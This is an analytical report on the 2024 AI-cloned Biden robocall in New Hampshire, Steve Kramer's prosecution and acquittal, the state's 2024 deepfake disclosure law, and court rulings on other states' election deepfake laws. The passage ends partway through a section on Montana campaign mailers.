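# Lessons of the Kramer robocall case for deepfake election law in New Hampshire and the United States

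## The robocall, the two charges and the acquittal

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters in the state received a robocall in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice advised them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, had written the script and paid for the imitation. New Hampshire prosecuted him under two election statutes, one on voter suppression and one on impersonating candidates, and in June 2025 a jury acquitted him on every count. Kramer had long admitted that the call was his, so the trial was about what the two statutes cover and what he had meant to do. Both questions matter in deciding whether deepfakes need their own election laws.

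Kramer's robocall combined a deepfake with caller ID spoofing. A robocall is an automated phone call that plays a recorded or artificial voice to many numbers. A deepfake is audio, video or an image digitally made or altered so that a real person appears to say or do something they did not. Caller ID spoofing makes a call display a number other than the one it comes from.

### The call and the disputed primary

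The most detailed account of the call is the *Forfeiture Order* (2024), in which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that regulates phone calls and broadcasting, fined Kramer $6 million. On the morning of Saturday, January 20, Kramer emailed a script to Paul Carpenter, an acquaintance who worked as a street magician in New Orleans and knew how to use AI tools. Carpenter ran the script through ElevenLabs voice-cloning software and, according to the email timestamps, sent back two versions in a little over an hour. Kramer's father paid Carpenter $150 on his son's behalf.

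In the recording, the imitation Biden accused Republicans of trying to draw Democratic and nonpartisan voters into the Republican primary and called it "a bunch of malarkey", a favourite Biden expression. The voice then told listeners, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election." It said that voting on Tuesday "only enables the Republicans in their quest to elect Donald Trump again" and that "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday." At the end, a different voice gave a number to call to opt out of further calls.

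That number, which also appeared on the caller ID, was the personal cellphone of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party. Kramer had found it in federal campaign finance filings, which listed Sullivan as treasurer of a group urging Democrats to write in Biden's name. He told investigators that he chose the number deliberately and that people in New Hampshire are more likely to answer a call from inside the state. Voice Broadcasting, a calling company, used Kramer's list of likely Democratic voters to place 9,581 calls by 7:12 that Sunday evening. The FCC took that figure from the records of the company whose equipment carried the calls. It counts calls placed, so presumably fewer people listened. Early reports had put the total between 5,000 and 25,000, based on an estimate by a call-monitoring service.

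Sullivan's group needed write-in votes because Biden was not on the ballot. At his request, the Democratic National Committee had taken away New Hampshire's traditional early place in the nominating calendar. The state held its primary on January 23 anyway, ahead of South Carolina and against the party's rules. Biden did not file or campaign there, but he won with about 64 percent of the vote, all from write-ins.

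The dispute over whether this primary counted had already become a legal one before Kramer's call. Ramer reports in *New Hampshire attorney general suggests national Dems broke law* that in early January the leaders of the DNC's rules committee told New Hampshire Democrats to teach the public that the vote was "non-binding" and "meaningless". The state's attorney general, John Formella, responded on January 8 with a cease-and-desist order. The New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024) told the committee that calling the primary meaningless was false and misleading and amounted to an attempt to deter people from voting. The order cited the same statute under which the state would later charge Kramer. In January 2024 the DNC was still threatening to refuse seats to the state's convention delegates, a threat it eventually dropped.

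### How investigators reached Kramer

Strangers began phoning Sullivan within minutes of the first calls. One woman said that President Biden had just called her and that she wanted to be taken off the list. Sullivan reported the matter to the attorney general's office the next morning. Investigators then asked the Industry Traceback Group, a telecom consortium that traces suspicious calls from carrier to carrier, to find the origin. The New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024) reports that the calls were traced through the carrier Lingo Telecom to Life Corporation, a Texas company. Life had the same owners as Voice Broadcasting, whose client was Kramer.

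Kramer at first kept quiet. On January 22 he texted Carpenter a news story about the calls and wrote "shhhhhhh". According to Carpenter, he also said that nobody could trace a spoofed call. Carpenter went public through NBC News on February 23, and Kramer accepted responsibility three days later.

Kramer has always said that he wanted to warn the country about AI. Ramer and Swenson (2024) reported in *Fake AI-generated Biden robocalls orchestrator faces $6m fine and criminal charges* that he told the Associated Press he had not been trying to influence the result. Kramer had done ballot-access work for Dean Phillips, a congressman running against Biden for the nomination, which suggested a less public-spirited motive. The Phillips campaign denied involvement, and Kramer said he had acted alone.

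### Two statutes written before voice cloning

In May 2024 the state charged Kramer with a felony and a misdemeanor for each of thirteen people who had received the call. The felony was voter suppression under section 659:40, III of the state's Revised Statutes Annotated (RSA). Under the New Hampshire General Court's *Bribing; Intimidation; Suppression*, a person commits this offense by knowingly attempting to prevent or deter another person from voting or registering, based on "fraudulent, deceptive, misleading, or spurious grounds or information".

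Because an attempt is enough, the prosecution did not have to prove that any voter stayed home because of the call. Kramer told reporters that Biden won easily and that the call therefore suppressed nothing, but that was not a defense to the charge. Knowledge also looked easy to prove, at least for the mechanics of the call, because Kramer wrote the script and chose the voice and the number.

The script's wording alone may not satisfy the deception element, because it never states that a person who votes in the primary loses the right to vote in November. "Save your vote" implies it, and the FCC read the phrase that way, but a listener could also take it as tactical advice, and bad tactical advice is an opinion. According to the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024), the charges also alleged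 that Kramer had disguised the source of the call and used a candidate's artificial voice. Those deceptions are much harder to dispute, since the advice plainly did not come from Biden or Sullivan. But to convict on that basis, a jury would have to read "grounds or information" as covering the speaker's identity as well as the message's content.

The misdemeanor came from RSA 666:7-a, the New Hampshire General Court's *Impersonation of Candidates*, which makes it an offence to place a telephone call in which the caller "falsely represents himself or herself as a candidate for office". The legislature passed this in 2003, and the wording fits a person on the line pretending to be the candidate. Kramer neither dialled nor spoke, so the state relied on the general rule that a person can be held responsible for the conduct of others. It alleged that Kramer had made the false representation himself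 or through someone for whom he was legally accountable. That rule addressed the dialling, but the jury still had to accept that playing a recording of an imitation Biden was a way for Kramer to represent *himself* as Biden, and that Biden was a "candidate for office" at the time.

Neither statute mentions computers, recordings or synthetic voices. The legislature last amended the suppression law in 2008 and the impersonation law in 2009. This helped the state as much as it hurt it, because prosecutors did not have to prove how Carpenter made the voice. Kramer could have faced the same 26 charges if a human mimic had read the script, and the attorney general had already invoked the suppression statute against the DNC over a letter. New Hampshire passed a deepfake law later in 2024, too late to apply to this call.

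Prosecutors did not charge Kramer under a statute that fit the robocall more closely. The New Hampshire General Court's *Misrepresenting Origin of Campaign Call* (RSA 664:14-b) forbids knowingly misrepresenting where a call comes from, including through false caller ID, if the call contains any information about a candidate or party. Kramer's script mentioned both parties and named Donald Trump. Under this statute, prosecutors would not have had to prove that Biden was a candidate or that anyone tried to keep voters at home.

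### The trial

Accounts from 2024 list 26 charges and accounts of the trial list 22. Both figures are right. The thirteen recipients lived in four counties, with five in Rockingham, three each in Belknap and Grafton, and two in Merrimack. According to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025), the only trial held covered eleven counts of each offence, which is the number left without Merrimack. The September 2024 case summary in Belknap Superior Court's *State v. Steven Kramer* (2024) also suggests that the Merrimack counts were left out, because it lists four related cases as consolidated and two others only as cross-references. This is still an inference, and the summary does not show what became of the missing counts. Each felony carried up to seven years in prison and each misdemeanor up to a year in jail, so the theoretical maximum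 for the 22 counts was 88 years.

The defence relied mainly on the status of the primary. Kramer's lawyer, Thomas Reid, argued that without the DNC's approval the vote was a straw poll, to which the suppression law did not apply. Prosecutors had tried to keep this from the jury as irrelevant and confusing. Judge Elizabeth Leonard refused in March 2025 because the DNC's actions and Kramer's understanding of them bore on his motive and intent (Ramer, *Consultant behind AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden goes on trial in New Hampshire*). She granted another request from the state, accepting as fact that New Hampshire had held its presidential primary, as defined by law, on January 23. Jurors would be told of that conclusion but would not have to accept it.

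These rulings left room for two different arguments. One is the legal argument that no real election took place, so there was no voting to suppress. This argument is weak because the state ran the polls, people cast ballots, and RSA 659:40 contains no exception for contests whose delegates a party might turn away. Secretary of State David Scanlan, called by the defence, gave testimony that either side could use. He said the primary is "designed to elect delegates to go to the national convention" and that accepting them is up to the party, as Litterst reported in *Secretary of State Scanlan testifies in trial of man accused*.

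The other argument is that if Kramer sincerely thought the vote was meaningless, perhaps he did not *knowingly* try to deter anyone from voting in the sense the statute requires. The script contains evidence on both sides. It calls the event the "New Hampshire Presidential Preference Primary" and mentions "voting this Tuesday", which suggests a real election. But it also praises voting Democratic "when our votes count", which suggests its writer had followed the DNC's dispute with the state.

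Reid also told jurors that the message never instructed anyone not to vote. The first half dozen prosecution witnesses contradicted him. "How else would one take it?" asked Theodore Bosen, a retired lawyer who had received the call.

Against the impersonation counts, the defence pointed out that the recording never gave Biden's name. This seems its weakest point, because the statute requires a false representation but no particular words, and Kramer had told investigators that he put "malarkey" in the script because it was Biden's "signature catchphrase". The woman who phoned Sullivan had no doubt about who had called her. The defence's other argument, that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary, was stronger. Biden had deliberately stayed off that ballot, RSA 666:7-a does not define "candidate", and the charges simply described the voice as a candidate's. The best reply available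 to the state was that the offence concerns a candidate "for office", and Biden was seeking re-election to the office of president whatever he did in New Hampshire.

Kramer also said he meant the call as a warning about AI. He testified that he was getting frequent calls from people who were using AI in campaigns, that the lack of rules worried him, and that he made a New Year's resolution to act. Newsday's *Consultant on trial for AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden* reports that he recalled thinking, "This is going to be my one good deed this year." The prosecutor, Brendan O'Donnell, pointed out that Kramer had paid Carpenter through his father's account, invented a client's name when emailing a company involved in the calls, and stayed away from the authorities until Carpenter exposed him. A person staging a public demonstration has little reason to do any of this. One fact supported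 Kramer's account. Months after the call, he told Sullivan that he had picked her number because she would go straight to the police and the press, and she had gone to the attorney general the morning after the call. Sullivan testified that she did not believe his explanation.

Even if Kramer's story is true, it is an awkward defence to the felony. A demonstration that fake voices can mislead voters works by misleading some of them, and having a good reason to mislead them does not show that he didn't intend to. The story was also hard to reconcile with Reid's opening statement, which presented the call as Kramer's "opinion and commentary" on the DNC. Jurors could still have taken either account as a reason to doubt that his purpose was ever to keep people from the polls.

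### The verdict

On June 13, 2025, the jury found Kramer not guilty on all 22 counts. Formella said that his office's commitment to enforcing election laws "remains steadfast" and that the office would keep working on the challenges that AI and other new technologies pose to elections.

*New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, Ramer's Associated Press report, said jurors "apparently agreed" with the defence, but that is the reporter's inference. A general verdict states only "guilty" or "not guilty" on each count, and jurors need not explain it. They had to acquit if they had a reasonable doubt about any one element, and different jurors may have doubted different ones. The acquittal on every count is at most a small clue to their reasoning. The argument that the call left out Biden's name could defeat only the misdemeanors, and the argument that it was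 a warning about AI bore mainly on the felonies. Only the straw-poll argument could, at a stretch, defeat both sets of charges, because a contest that is not an election has no voters to deter or candidates to impersonate. But the jury could just as well have acquitted on the two offences for different reasons, or out of irritation with the DNC.

The verdict sets no precedent, so a prosecutor could bring the same charges against the next person who makes such a call. Because the prosecution cannot appeal an acquittal, no higher court will use this case to decide whether a cloned voice counts as "information" or a write-in favourite as a "candidate". The constitutional rule against double jeopardy bars the state from trying Kramer again on those 22 counts. The acquittal did not cancel the FCC's fine, which Kramer said he would not pay, or end a civil suit by the League of Women Voters. Both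 rested on other laws, and neither required proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

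## New Hampshire's 2024 deepfake law, tested on the robocall

Lawmakers had a draft of New Hampshire's election deepfake law three months before Kramer's robocall, though much of the press presented the law as the state's answer to him. Watkins, in *Artificial intelligence in elections generates apprehension and acceptance*, wrote that the robocalls "set into motion" a number of AI bills, and the title of The Hill's *New Hampshire House passes AI election rules after Biden deepfake* suggests the same sequence. The law took effect on August 1, 2024, six months after the call, and fits the robocall less well than one would expect of a law written with that call in mind.

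### A bill older than the call

The earliest listed draft of House Bill 1596, *Requiring a disclosure of deceptive artificial intelligence usage in political advertising* (2023), from the New Hampshire General Court (the state legislature), is dated October 23, 2023. It already contained the core of the final law, a ban on distributing unlabeled deepfakes of candidates within 90 days of an election. Angela Brennan, a Democrat from Bow, sponsored it with ten other legislators, including Republicans. The bill went onto the docket in December, with a formal introduction date of January 3, 2024, eighteen days before the call. NHPR's *New Hampshire lawmakers take on AI in political ads* reported that Kramer later said he had wanted to spur lawmakers into action, but they were already working on political deepfakes before his call.

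The House Election Law Committee held its hearing on the bill on February 6, two weeks after the primary. In March the committee split 10 to 10 and sent the bill to the floor without a recommendation. The full House passed it by voice vote on March 28, without debate. The Senate made changes in May. According to the New Hampshire General Court's docket for the bill (2024), a House motion to reject the Senate's version without asking for negotiations, which would have killed the bill, failed by 184 votes to 166. The House then voted 182 to 168 to negotiate. Both chambers accepted the compromise on June 13. Governor Chris Sununu signed the bill on August 2, a day after its stated effective date.

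Supporters used the robocall to argue for the bill. Thomas Cormen, a cosponsor and former Dartmouth computer science professor, cited it just before the House vote in Granite Post's *Deepfakes do not Belong in our Democracy* (2024). He called the fake Biden "not a particularly good one, but good enough to fool some people", and complained that the bill had become a partisan issue in committee. Roll Call's *States move to label deepfake political ads* (2024) reported that the bill's backers thought tracing such calls afterwards was not enough. In NHPR's *New Hampshire law requires more transparency in AI-generated political ads*, Brennan gave a broader reason, that deepfake tools had become easier to get. The call may well have helped the bill move from a tied committee to an undebated floor vote, but the docket does not record why anyone voted as they did.

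### What the law requires

The New Hampshire General Court's *Synthetic Media and Deceptive and Fraudulent Deepfakes* (RSA 664:14-c) is a disclosure law. It allows an election deepfake that carries a prescribed label, whereas a prohibition law bans certain election deepfakes even if they are labeled.

The New Hampshire law applies to anyone, whether a campaign or a private individual, who distributes a message made with AI within 90 days of an election that has a candidate on the ballot. It covers a person who "knows or should have known" that the message is a deepfake of "a candidate, election official, or party on the state or local ballot". The message need not be an advertisement, despite the bill's title, and the state does not have to prove that the distributor meant to fool anyone or affect the result. Under the "should have known" standard, carelessness can be enough, whereas the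 voter suppression statute requires a knowing attempt, which is much harder to prove.

The statute defines a deepfake as media in which a person's face, body or voice has been "digitally altered" so that they appear to be someone else, or to say or do something they never said or did. "Altered" is an odd word for a cloned voice, since Carpenter's software generated new speech rather than editing a recording of Biden. A defence lawyer could argue that the definition therefore excludes cloned voices, but the argument would probably be weak, because the ban covers messages "created using" generative AI and the label contains the words "manipulated or generated". The October draft was clearer because it relied on the term "synthetic media", which covered anything created or manipulated by digital means, and its test was how the result would appear to a reasonable person. The final text still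 defines synthetic media but otherwise uses the term only in the section's title.

The law sets the wording of the label. For a phone call, it is "This audio has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence technology and depicts speech ...". For other media, "image" or "video" replaces "audio". In an audio message, a voice must read the label clearly at the start and the end and, if the recording is longer than two minutes, at least every two minutes in between. In a video, the label must stay on screen throughout, in type at least as large as any other text.

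The law exempts online platforms for content that others provide. News organisations may show a deepfake in a genuine report about it if they acknowledge the doubts about its authenticity. Broadcasters, publishers and websites may carry one for payment if they do not alter the sponsor's disclaimer. In June 2024, House and Senate negotiators used the New Hampshire General Court's *Amendment 2024-2267CofC to HB1596* (2024) to add an exemption for individuals who share a deepfake with no reasonable way of knowing that it is one. The law also exempts satire, parody and material that depends substantially on a human impersonator working without AI. The exemption for paid carriers does not list calling companies, so a firm like Voice Broadcasting would have to argue that it neither knew nor should have known what it was sending out.

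A candidate or election official depicted in an unlawful deepfake can ask a court to stop its publication and can sue the sponsor for damages. The court may award attorneys' fees to the winning side. Voters have no right to sue under this section, and Kathy Sullivan would not have one either, because Kramer used her phone number but not her voice. An injunction would have helped Biden little, because the calls were over by Sunday evening.

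These remedies apply to a "deceptive and fraudulent deepfake", a phrase that the final text does not define, apparently because of hurried redrafting. The October draft defined it. Brennan's amendment of March 19, 2024, the New Hampshire General Court's *Amendment 2024-1209h to HB1596* (2024), replaced the phrase with "deepfake" and removed the right to sue. Her amendment eight days later, the New Hampshire General Court's *Amendment 2024-1363h to HB1596* (2024), restored the right to sue and the phrase but not the definition. A court could read the phrase to mean any deepfake that breaks the ban, or it could require a candidate who sues to prove deception and fraud, which a prosecutor would not have to do.

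The deepfake section contains no criminal penalty of its own, but chapter 664, which includes it, has a catch-all clause in RSA 664:21, IV (New Hampshire General Court, *Penalty*). A natural person who "otherwise violates any provision of this chapter" is guilty of a misdemeanor, and any other legal person is guilty of a felony. On its face, this clause covers the deepfake section. The result is lopsided, since the consultant behind a robocall would face a misdemeanor while a company that knowingly distributed it would face a felony.

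In the fiscal note that the New Hampshire General Court attached to the bill in December 2023, the state's Department of Justice said it expected its Election Law Unit to handle prosecutions and warned that the unit was small. At full strength, the unit had two lawyers, two investigators and a paralegal, with no special software or training for telling fakes from genuine recordings. These limits would make it much harder to investigate an anonymous online video, but they mattered less with Kramer because call records led to him and Carpenter explained how he had made the voice.

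### Whether it would have reached Kramer

If the law had been in force in January 2024, the call would easily have met most of its requirements. The call was made with AI, went out within the 90-day window and had no label, and Kramer knew that the voice was fake. Nothing about the recording suggested satire. Kramer left the dialling to a calling company, but prosecutors could have used the same rule on responsibility for other people's conduct that they used at his trial.

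The defence would also have had a harder time claiming that the primary was only a straw poll. RSA 664:1, in the New Hampshire General Court's *Political Expenditures and Contributions*, expressly extends the chapter's rules on political advertising and enforcement to presidential primaries. Other candidates were on the ballot, so the primary was the kind of election the deepfake section describes.

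The law might not cover the robocall because Biden was a write-in candidate. It protects "a candidate, election official, or party on the state or local ballot". If the last six words describe only "party", Biden needed only to be a candidate. There is a decent argument for this reading, because election officials do not appear on the ballot as such, so the words cannot sensibly apply to everyone in the list. But the drafting history suggests otherwise. Until May 2024 the bill read "a candidate or party on the state or local ballot", which most naturally means that both must be on it. The Senate then added "election official", as the New Hampshire General Court's amended text of May 2024 shows, and there is no sign that senators meant to change who counted as a candidate. Under the earlier meaning, the law does not protect a candidate whose name the state did not print on the ballot. Prosecutors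 would also struggle to argue that the recording was a deepfake of the Democratic Party, because a party has no voice to imitate.

Whether Biden was a candidate is an easier question, at least under the current law. The chapter now treats people as candidates if they have raised or spent money to win a nomination or an office, or have agreed to let others do so. Biden's national re-election campaign was doing this. But this wording took effect only in January 2025, so the state could use it against someone who repeated the call now but could not simply apply it to the January 2024 call.

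If Biden's name had been on the ballot, the case would have been much easier to prove under the deepfake law than the one the state lost. Prosecutors would not have had to prove that Kramer tried to keep anyone from voting, or that he represented *himself* as Biden. Kramer could not have defended himself by saying he meant to warn the country, because he left out the label, which is itself a warning. But Biden was a write-in candidate, so the defence would have had a better argument than it had under the impersonation statute, which does not mention a ballot. The ballot wording was already in the October draft, and lawmakers kept it when they amended the bill in the spring of 2024 with the robocall in mind.

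### A label, a mimic and an official's voice

If the recording had included the label at the start and the end, RSA 664:14-c would have allowed it, whatever the voice told Democrats about saving their vote. The section addresses whether listeners know the voice is fake. The suppression statute covers bad advice about voting, but the label would have weakened that charge too, by removing the pretence that the advice came from Biden. Someone who wants to deceive voters is unlikely to label the recording, however. Ben Colman, who runs the deepfake-detection company Reality Defender, told a US Senate subcommittee that bad actors "just aren't going to follow the rules", as Roll Call reported. Colman was talking about watermarks, but the point also applies to spoken labels. Against such people, the labelling requirement is useful mainly because a breach is easy to prove.

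The section would not cover a human mimic reading the same script, because the ban applies only to messages made with AI and the law exempts human impersonators. Yet voters would have heard much the same call. Scanlan (2024), in *Testimony of David Scanlan, New Hampshire Secretary of State*, told the same subcommittee, "A live voice impersonator could have accomplished the same thing." He was concerned about how easily Kramer had done it with AI. That is a fair reason for lawmakers to worry more about cloning than about mimicry, but it is an awkward basis for separating lawful from unlawful deception. Someone who spliced old Biden speeches together by hand on a computer would also not have broken the ban, because no AI was involved, even though the result would have been a deepfake as the statute defines it.

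The law adds the most protection when the cloned voice belongs to an election official. Suppose the robocall had used a clone of Scanlan's voice to announce a new date for the primary. The candidate impersonation statute does not cover officials, and neither did HB 1596 as Brennan introduced it. Scanlan asked for that protection in his testimony on April 16, a week before the Senate committee's hearing on the bill, and the Senate added it in May. Under the final law, he could sue without being a candidate. The chapter's definitions do not include "election official", so it could be disputed whether the term covers a volunteer at a polling place, though hardly whether it covers the secretary of state. The section would still not cover a clone of Sullivan's voice, because she was neither a candidate nor an official.

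### The companion felony

HB 1596 was one of three coordinated AI bills. Another, HB 1432, created a crime that is not limited to elections. *Fraudulent Use of Deepfakes* (New Hampshire General Court, 2024, RSA 638:26-a), in force since January 1, 2025, applies to anyone who knowingly makes, distributes or presents a deepfake of an identifiable individual with the aim of "embarrassing, harassing, entrapping, defaming, extorting, or otherwise causing any financial or reputational harm". The offence is a class B felony carrying up to seven years in prison. If the deepfake leads to the arrest of the person it depicts, that is a second felony.

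HB 1432, the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to prohibiting certain uses of deepfakes* (2024), has no 90-day window and no exception for labeled deepfakes, although it has similar exemptions for news, satire and human mimicry. It also lets victims sue, and it bars people from registering as lobbyists if a court has convicted them or found them liable over a deepfake connected with their lobbying.

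Biden's absence from the ballot would not matter under this statute. It covers makers as well as distributors, so it would have covered Carpenter too. The difficulty would be proving the required purpose. Citizens Count's *NH legislators take action on AI*, a guide to that year's bills, called ill intent and harm "key" to HB 1432. Kramer's script was aimed at voters and had Biden make a political argument, without making him confess to anything or look foolish. Prosecutors could say that Kramer, who had worked for a rival, wanted to embarrass the president with a poor write-in result. But losing votes is a different kind of harm from losing money or reputation, and a jury would have to infer the purpose from a script that never attacks Biden. The statute applies much more clearly to a fake recording of a candidate admitting to a crime.

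An earlier version of HB 1432 would have suited the robocall better than either law that passed. The New Hampshire General Court's *relative to prohibiting certain uses of artificial intelligence* (2023), the text as introduced in December 2023, barred AI deepfakes of any identifiable person that advocated, even by implication, the success or defeat of a party, measure or person at any election. Each violation carried a civil penalty of $5,000, even if the deepfake was labeled. Under that text, the attorney general could have ignored the question of Biden's candidacy and argued that telling his likely supporters to stay home was a way of working for his defeat. Lawmakers removed this prohibition and kept HB 1596's label rule. Even that milder rule drew objections on free speech grounds, according to Citizens Count. HB 1500 would have set stricter penalties for misleading synthetic media close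 to elections, but it went to interim study, as the National Law Review reported.

### The law since the acquittal

Cormen and six colleagues tried to widen the deepfake law in early 2025, before Kramer's trial. Their bill, the New Hampshire General Court's *preventing the dissemination of deepfake materials of political candidates before an election* (2025), would have replaced "artificial intelligence" in the ban with "synthetic media technology", meaning any digital technology capable of producing such media. The new term would have covered the hand-spliced Biden speech but not the human mimic. The bill did not change the wording about the ballot. The Election Law Committee recommended against it, 10 to 7. The House killed it on March 20, 2025, by 201 to 169, according to the General Court's docket.

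The acquittal that June brought no visible change to the state's election law. In mid-2026 the official code still showed the deepfake section, the suppression statute and the impersonation statute unamended. The legislature has continued to regulate AI. Orrick's *New Hampshire* lists a law on "responsive generative communication" by online services that took effect in January 2026, but it does not deal with elections. No bill introduced since the verdict to amend the deepfake section has come to light. No prosecution or lawsuit under the section has come to light either, although a cease-and-desist order from the attorney general could easily have gone unreported.

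## State deepfake election laws and the First Amendment

No constitutional challenge to New Hampshire's deepfake law has come to light, but federal judges have ruled against similar laws in California, Hawaii and Montana. By June 2026, 31 states had passed election deepfake laws, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) count cited in the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026). Of these, 28 had disclosure laws, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibited certain election deepfakes even if they were labeled.

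### How the laws spread

California and Texas passed the first election deepfake laws in 2019. A law review note, *Election Integrity and the First Amendment*, counted four states with such laws by late 2023. The R Street Institute, a think tank, counted 20 by November 2024, 15 of which had passed theirs that year. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Annual Report* recorded a rise from 21 states to 28 during 2025.

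These totals differ partly because the trackers count different things. NCSL's 31 states include California and Hawaii, although courts had already struck down laws in both. *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind* (Curi and Deehan, 2026) used the same data to report 29 states with laws in effect. Classifications also vary. R Street first described 18 of its 20 states as requiring disclosure, but its *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025) reduced that number to 17 and moved California to the prohibitions. California is hard to classify because it passed several laws. One, AB 2839, banned most deceptive election deepfakes outright. Another, AB 2355, applies only to advertisements by political committees (Holtzman Vogel, *Don't California My Arizona*).

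The Kramer robocall probably helped some state deepfake election laws pass, but states had begun passing such laws years earlier. California and Texas acted more than four years before the call, Minnesota passed its ban in 2023, and New Hampshire's own bill was already in draft when the call went out. The call came at the start of the busiest year for these laws and gave legislators a vivid example, which California cited in its findings in support of AB 2839. The coming presidential election and voice-cloning tools that anyone could buy also gave legislators reason to act.

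### Which designs fit the robocall

Louisiana's May 2026 law fits Kramer's call better than New Hampshire's does. It requires a disclosure at the start of a campaign call that uses AI to reproduce a public figure's voice. Biden was a public figure whether or not his name was on a ballot, and the rule, as the Kansas Press Association describes it, does not seem to depend on the caller's intent. The state's board of ethics enforces the law with civil fines, so enforcement would not depend on a criminal jury.

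The fines are small, however, at up to $2,500 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. If a batch of 9,581 calls counts as one violation, a consultant could treat the fine as a business expense. In June 2026, Louisiana passed a separate law on campaign advertisements with penalties of up to two years in prison, but it excludes candidates for federal office, so it doesn't require a label on a fake video of a congressional candidate.

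Labeling the call would not have exempted Kramer from Maryland's prohibition, in force since June 2026. A violation carries up to five years in prison, but prosecutors must prove that the person knowingly or recklessly used a deepfake to produce materially false information, with an aim such as influencing a voting decision, and that a voter suffered harm or the person intended it. The statute does not define harm. Kramer's claim that he was only warning the country about AI would be relevant, as it was at his trial. A violation of Louisiana's rule is much easier to prove, though the rule punishes the failure to disclose rather than the attempt to mislead voters.

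### The constitutional objection

The fullest judicial treatment of the First Amendment objection is *Kohls v. Bonta*, in which Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down the state's AB 2839 on August 29, 2025. The plaintiffs included Christopher Kohls, who makes parody videos of politicians, and the Babylon Bee, a satirical website.

A law is content-based if it applies to speech because of the speech's subject or message. AB 2839 was content-based because it covered deceptive media about candidates, officials and voting equipment. Mendez found that it was also viewpoint-based, which is even harder to defend. The law allowed lawsuits over deepfakes likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in an election, but not over flattering ones, such as a fake video of a senator rescuing a drowning child.

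California replied that AB 2839 resembled fraud and defamation laws, which the First Amendment has long allowed. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that a statement does not lose protection just because it is false. Fraud and defamation usually require actual harm in addition to falsity. AB 2839 required only that harm be "reasonably likely", and it let almost anyone who received a deepfake sue, even over a repost. Mendez therefore declined to treat AB 2839 as a type of fraud or defamation law.

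Strict scrutiny therefore applied. Under this test, which covers most laws that restrict speech by its content, the state must show a compelling interest and pursue it by narrowly tailored means. California met the first requirement. Mendez accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and cited the New Hampshire robocall, which he said "explicitly encouraged voters not to go to the polls". A jury had acquitted Kramer eleven weeks earlier, but a state can have good reason to prevent such calls even if jurors doubted the case against one caller.

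California lost on the question of narrow tailoring. A state may not restrict speech if a less restrictive measure would serve its purpose, and Mendez thought several might. People depicted in deepfakes could already sue for defamation or invasion of privacy. The legislature could have let only injured candidates sue, or limited the law to false speech that actually causes voter interference. It could also have targeted provable falsehoods about when, where and how to vote, but such a law probably would not have covered Kramer's robocall, because the script gave the correct day for the primary.

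Another alternative is counterspeech, which means answering a false statement with a true one. California's expert said that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for governments to correct. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add corrections to posts. Mendez found that the state had no substantial evidence that such methods would fail. The state's argument seems stronger for robocalls than for online videos, since nobody can attach a note to a phone call, and Kramer's went out two days before the vote. Even so, the fake was in the news by the next day, though nobody knows how many of the people who answered the call heard the correction.

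The remaining dispute is over labels. States argue that a label leaves the speech in circulation and tells voters how it was made, much as campaign finance laws make advertisers say who paid, so courts should apply a more lenient test than strict scrutiny. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California disagreed, because a required label forces speakers to say words they did not choose. AB 2839 required labels even on parody, in type so large that they could fill the screen. Judge Mendez wrote that such a label "would kill the joke". That reasoning is persuasive for comedy, but it does little to help someone whose message works only if listeners believe the voice is real.

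Mendez also struck down AB 2655, a companion law that would have required large platforms to remove election deepfakes that users reported, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025).

Legal scholars disagree about whether a better statute could survive. *Destined to Deceive*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, argues that deepfake laws serve compelling interests and can meet the constitutional test if they impose liability for foreseeable harm. Mendez's objection to harm that is only "reasonably likely" would be a serious obstacle to that proposal in court.

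### Hawaii and Minnesota

Hawaii's law, Act 191, was closer to New Hampshire's because it allowed otherwise illegal deepfakes if they were labeled. Judge Shanlyn Park struck it down on January 30, 2026, in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez*. The law applied to people who recklessly disregarded the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people voted, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). Park found this too vague because speakers would have to guess at the risk and officials could let their own politics influence how they judged it.

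Park also found that Hawaii had not shown why counterspeech, voter education or existing laws were inadequate. The state's own expert agreed that education would help people spot deepfakes, but objected mainly that it would take more resources than a ban. The Supreme Court does not accept saving money or effort as a reason to restrict speech. As of August 2026, NCSL still listed the California and Hawaii laws as struck down, as Curi and Deehan reported.

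Minnesota's law is harsher than either, yet the state can still enforce it. It has no exemption for satire, and repeat offenders could face up to five years in prison, according to a commentary in Reason's *Artificial Intelligence*. Kohls and a Republican state legislator, Mary Franson, challenged the law in *Kohls v. Ellison*. On February 9, 2026, a federal appeals court refused to suspend it for Franson, who had waited 16 months after its passage to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The court based its ruling on her delay and did not decide whether the ban is constitutional. X Corp., the owner of X, sued separately in 2025 in *X Corp. v. Ellison*. No decision on the merits of either Minnesota case has come to light.

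### Montana's altered flyers

The most recent ruling arose from mailers by Accountability in State Government, a political committee run by Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator in Montana. The committee attacked legislators' voting records before the 2026 primary. According to Monforton and Schulman (2026), in *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, two of the mailers used altered images of candidates with pride flags and preferred-pronoun pins to criticise legislation they had supported. A third attacked a vote to raise the gas tax by showing a candidate holding a gas pump that spilled dollar bills, with the price displayed as an "Arm" and a "Leg".

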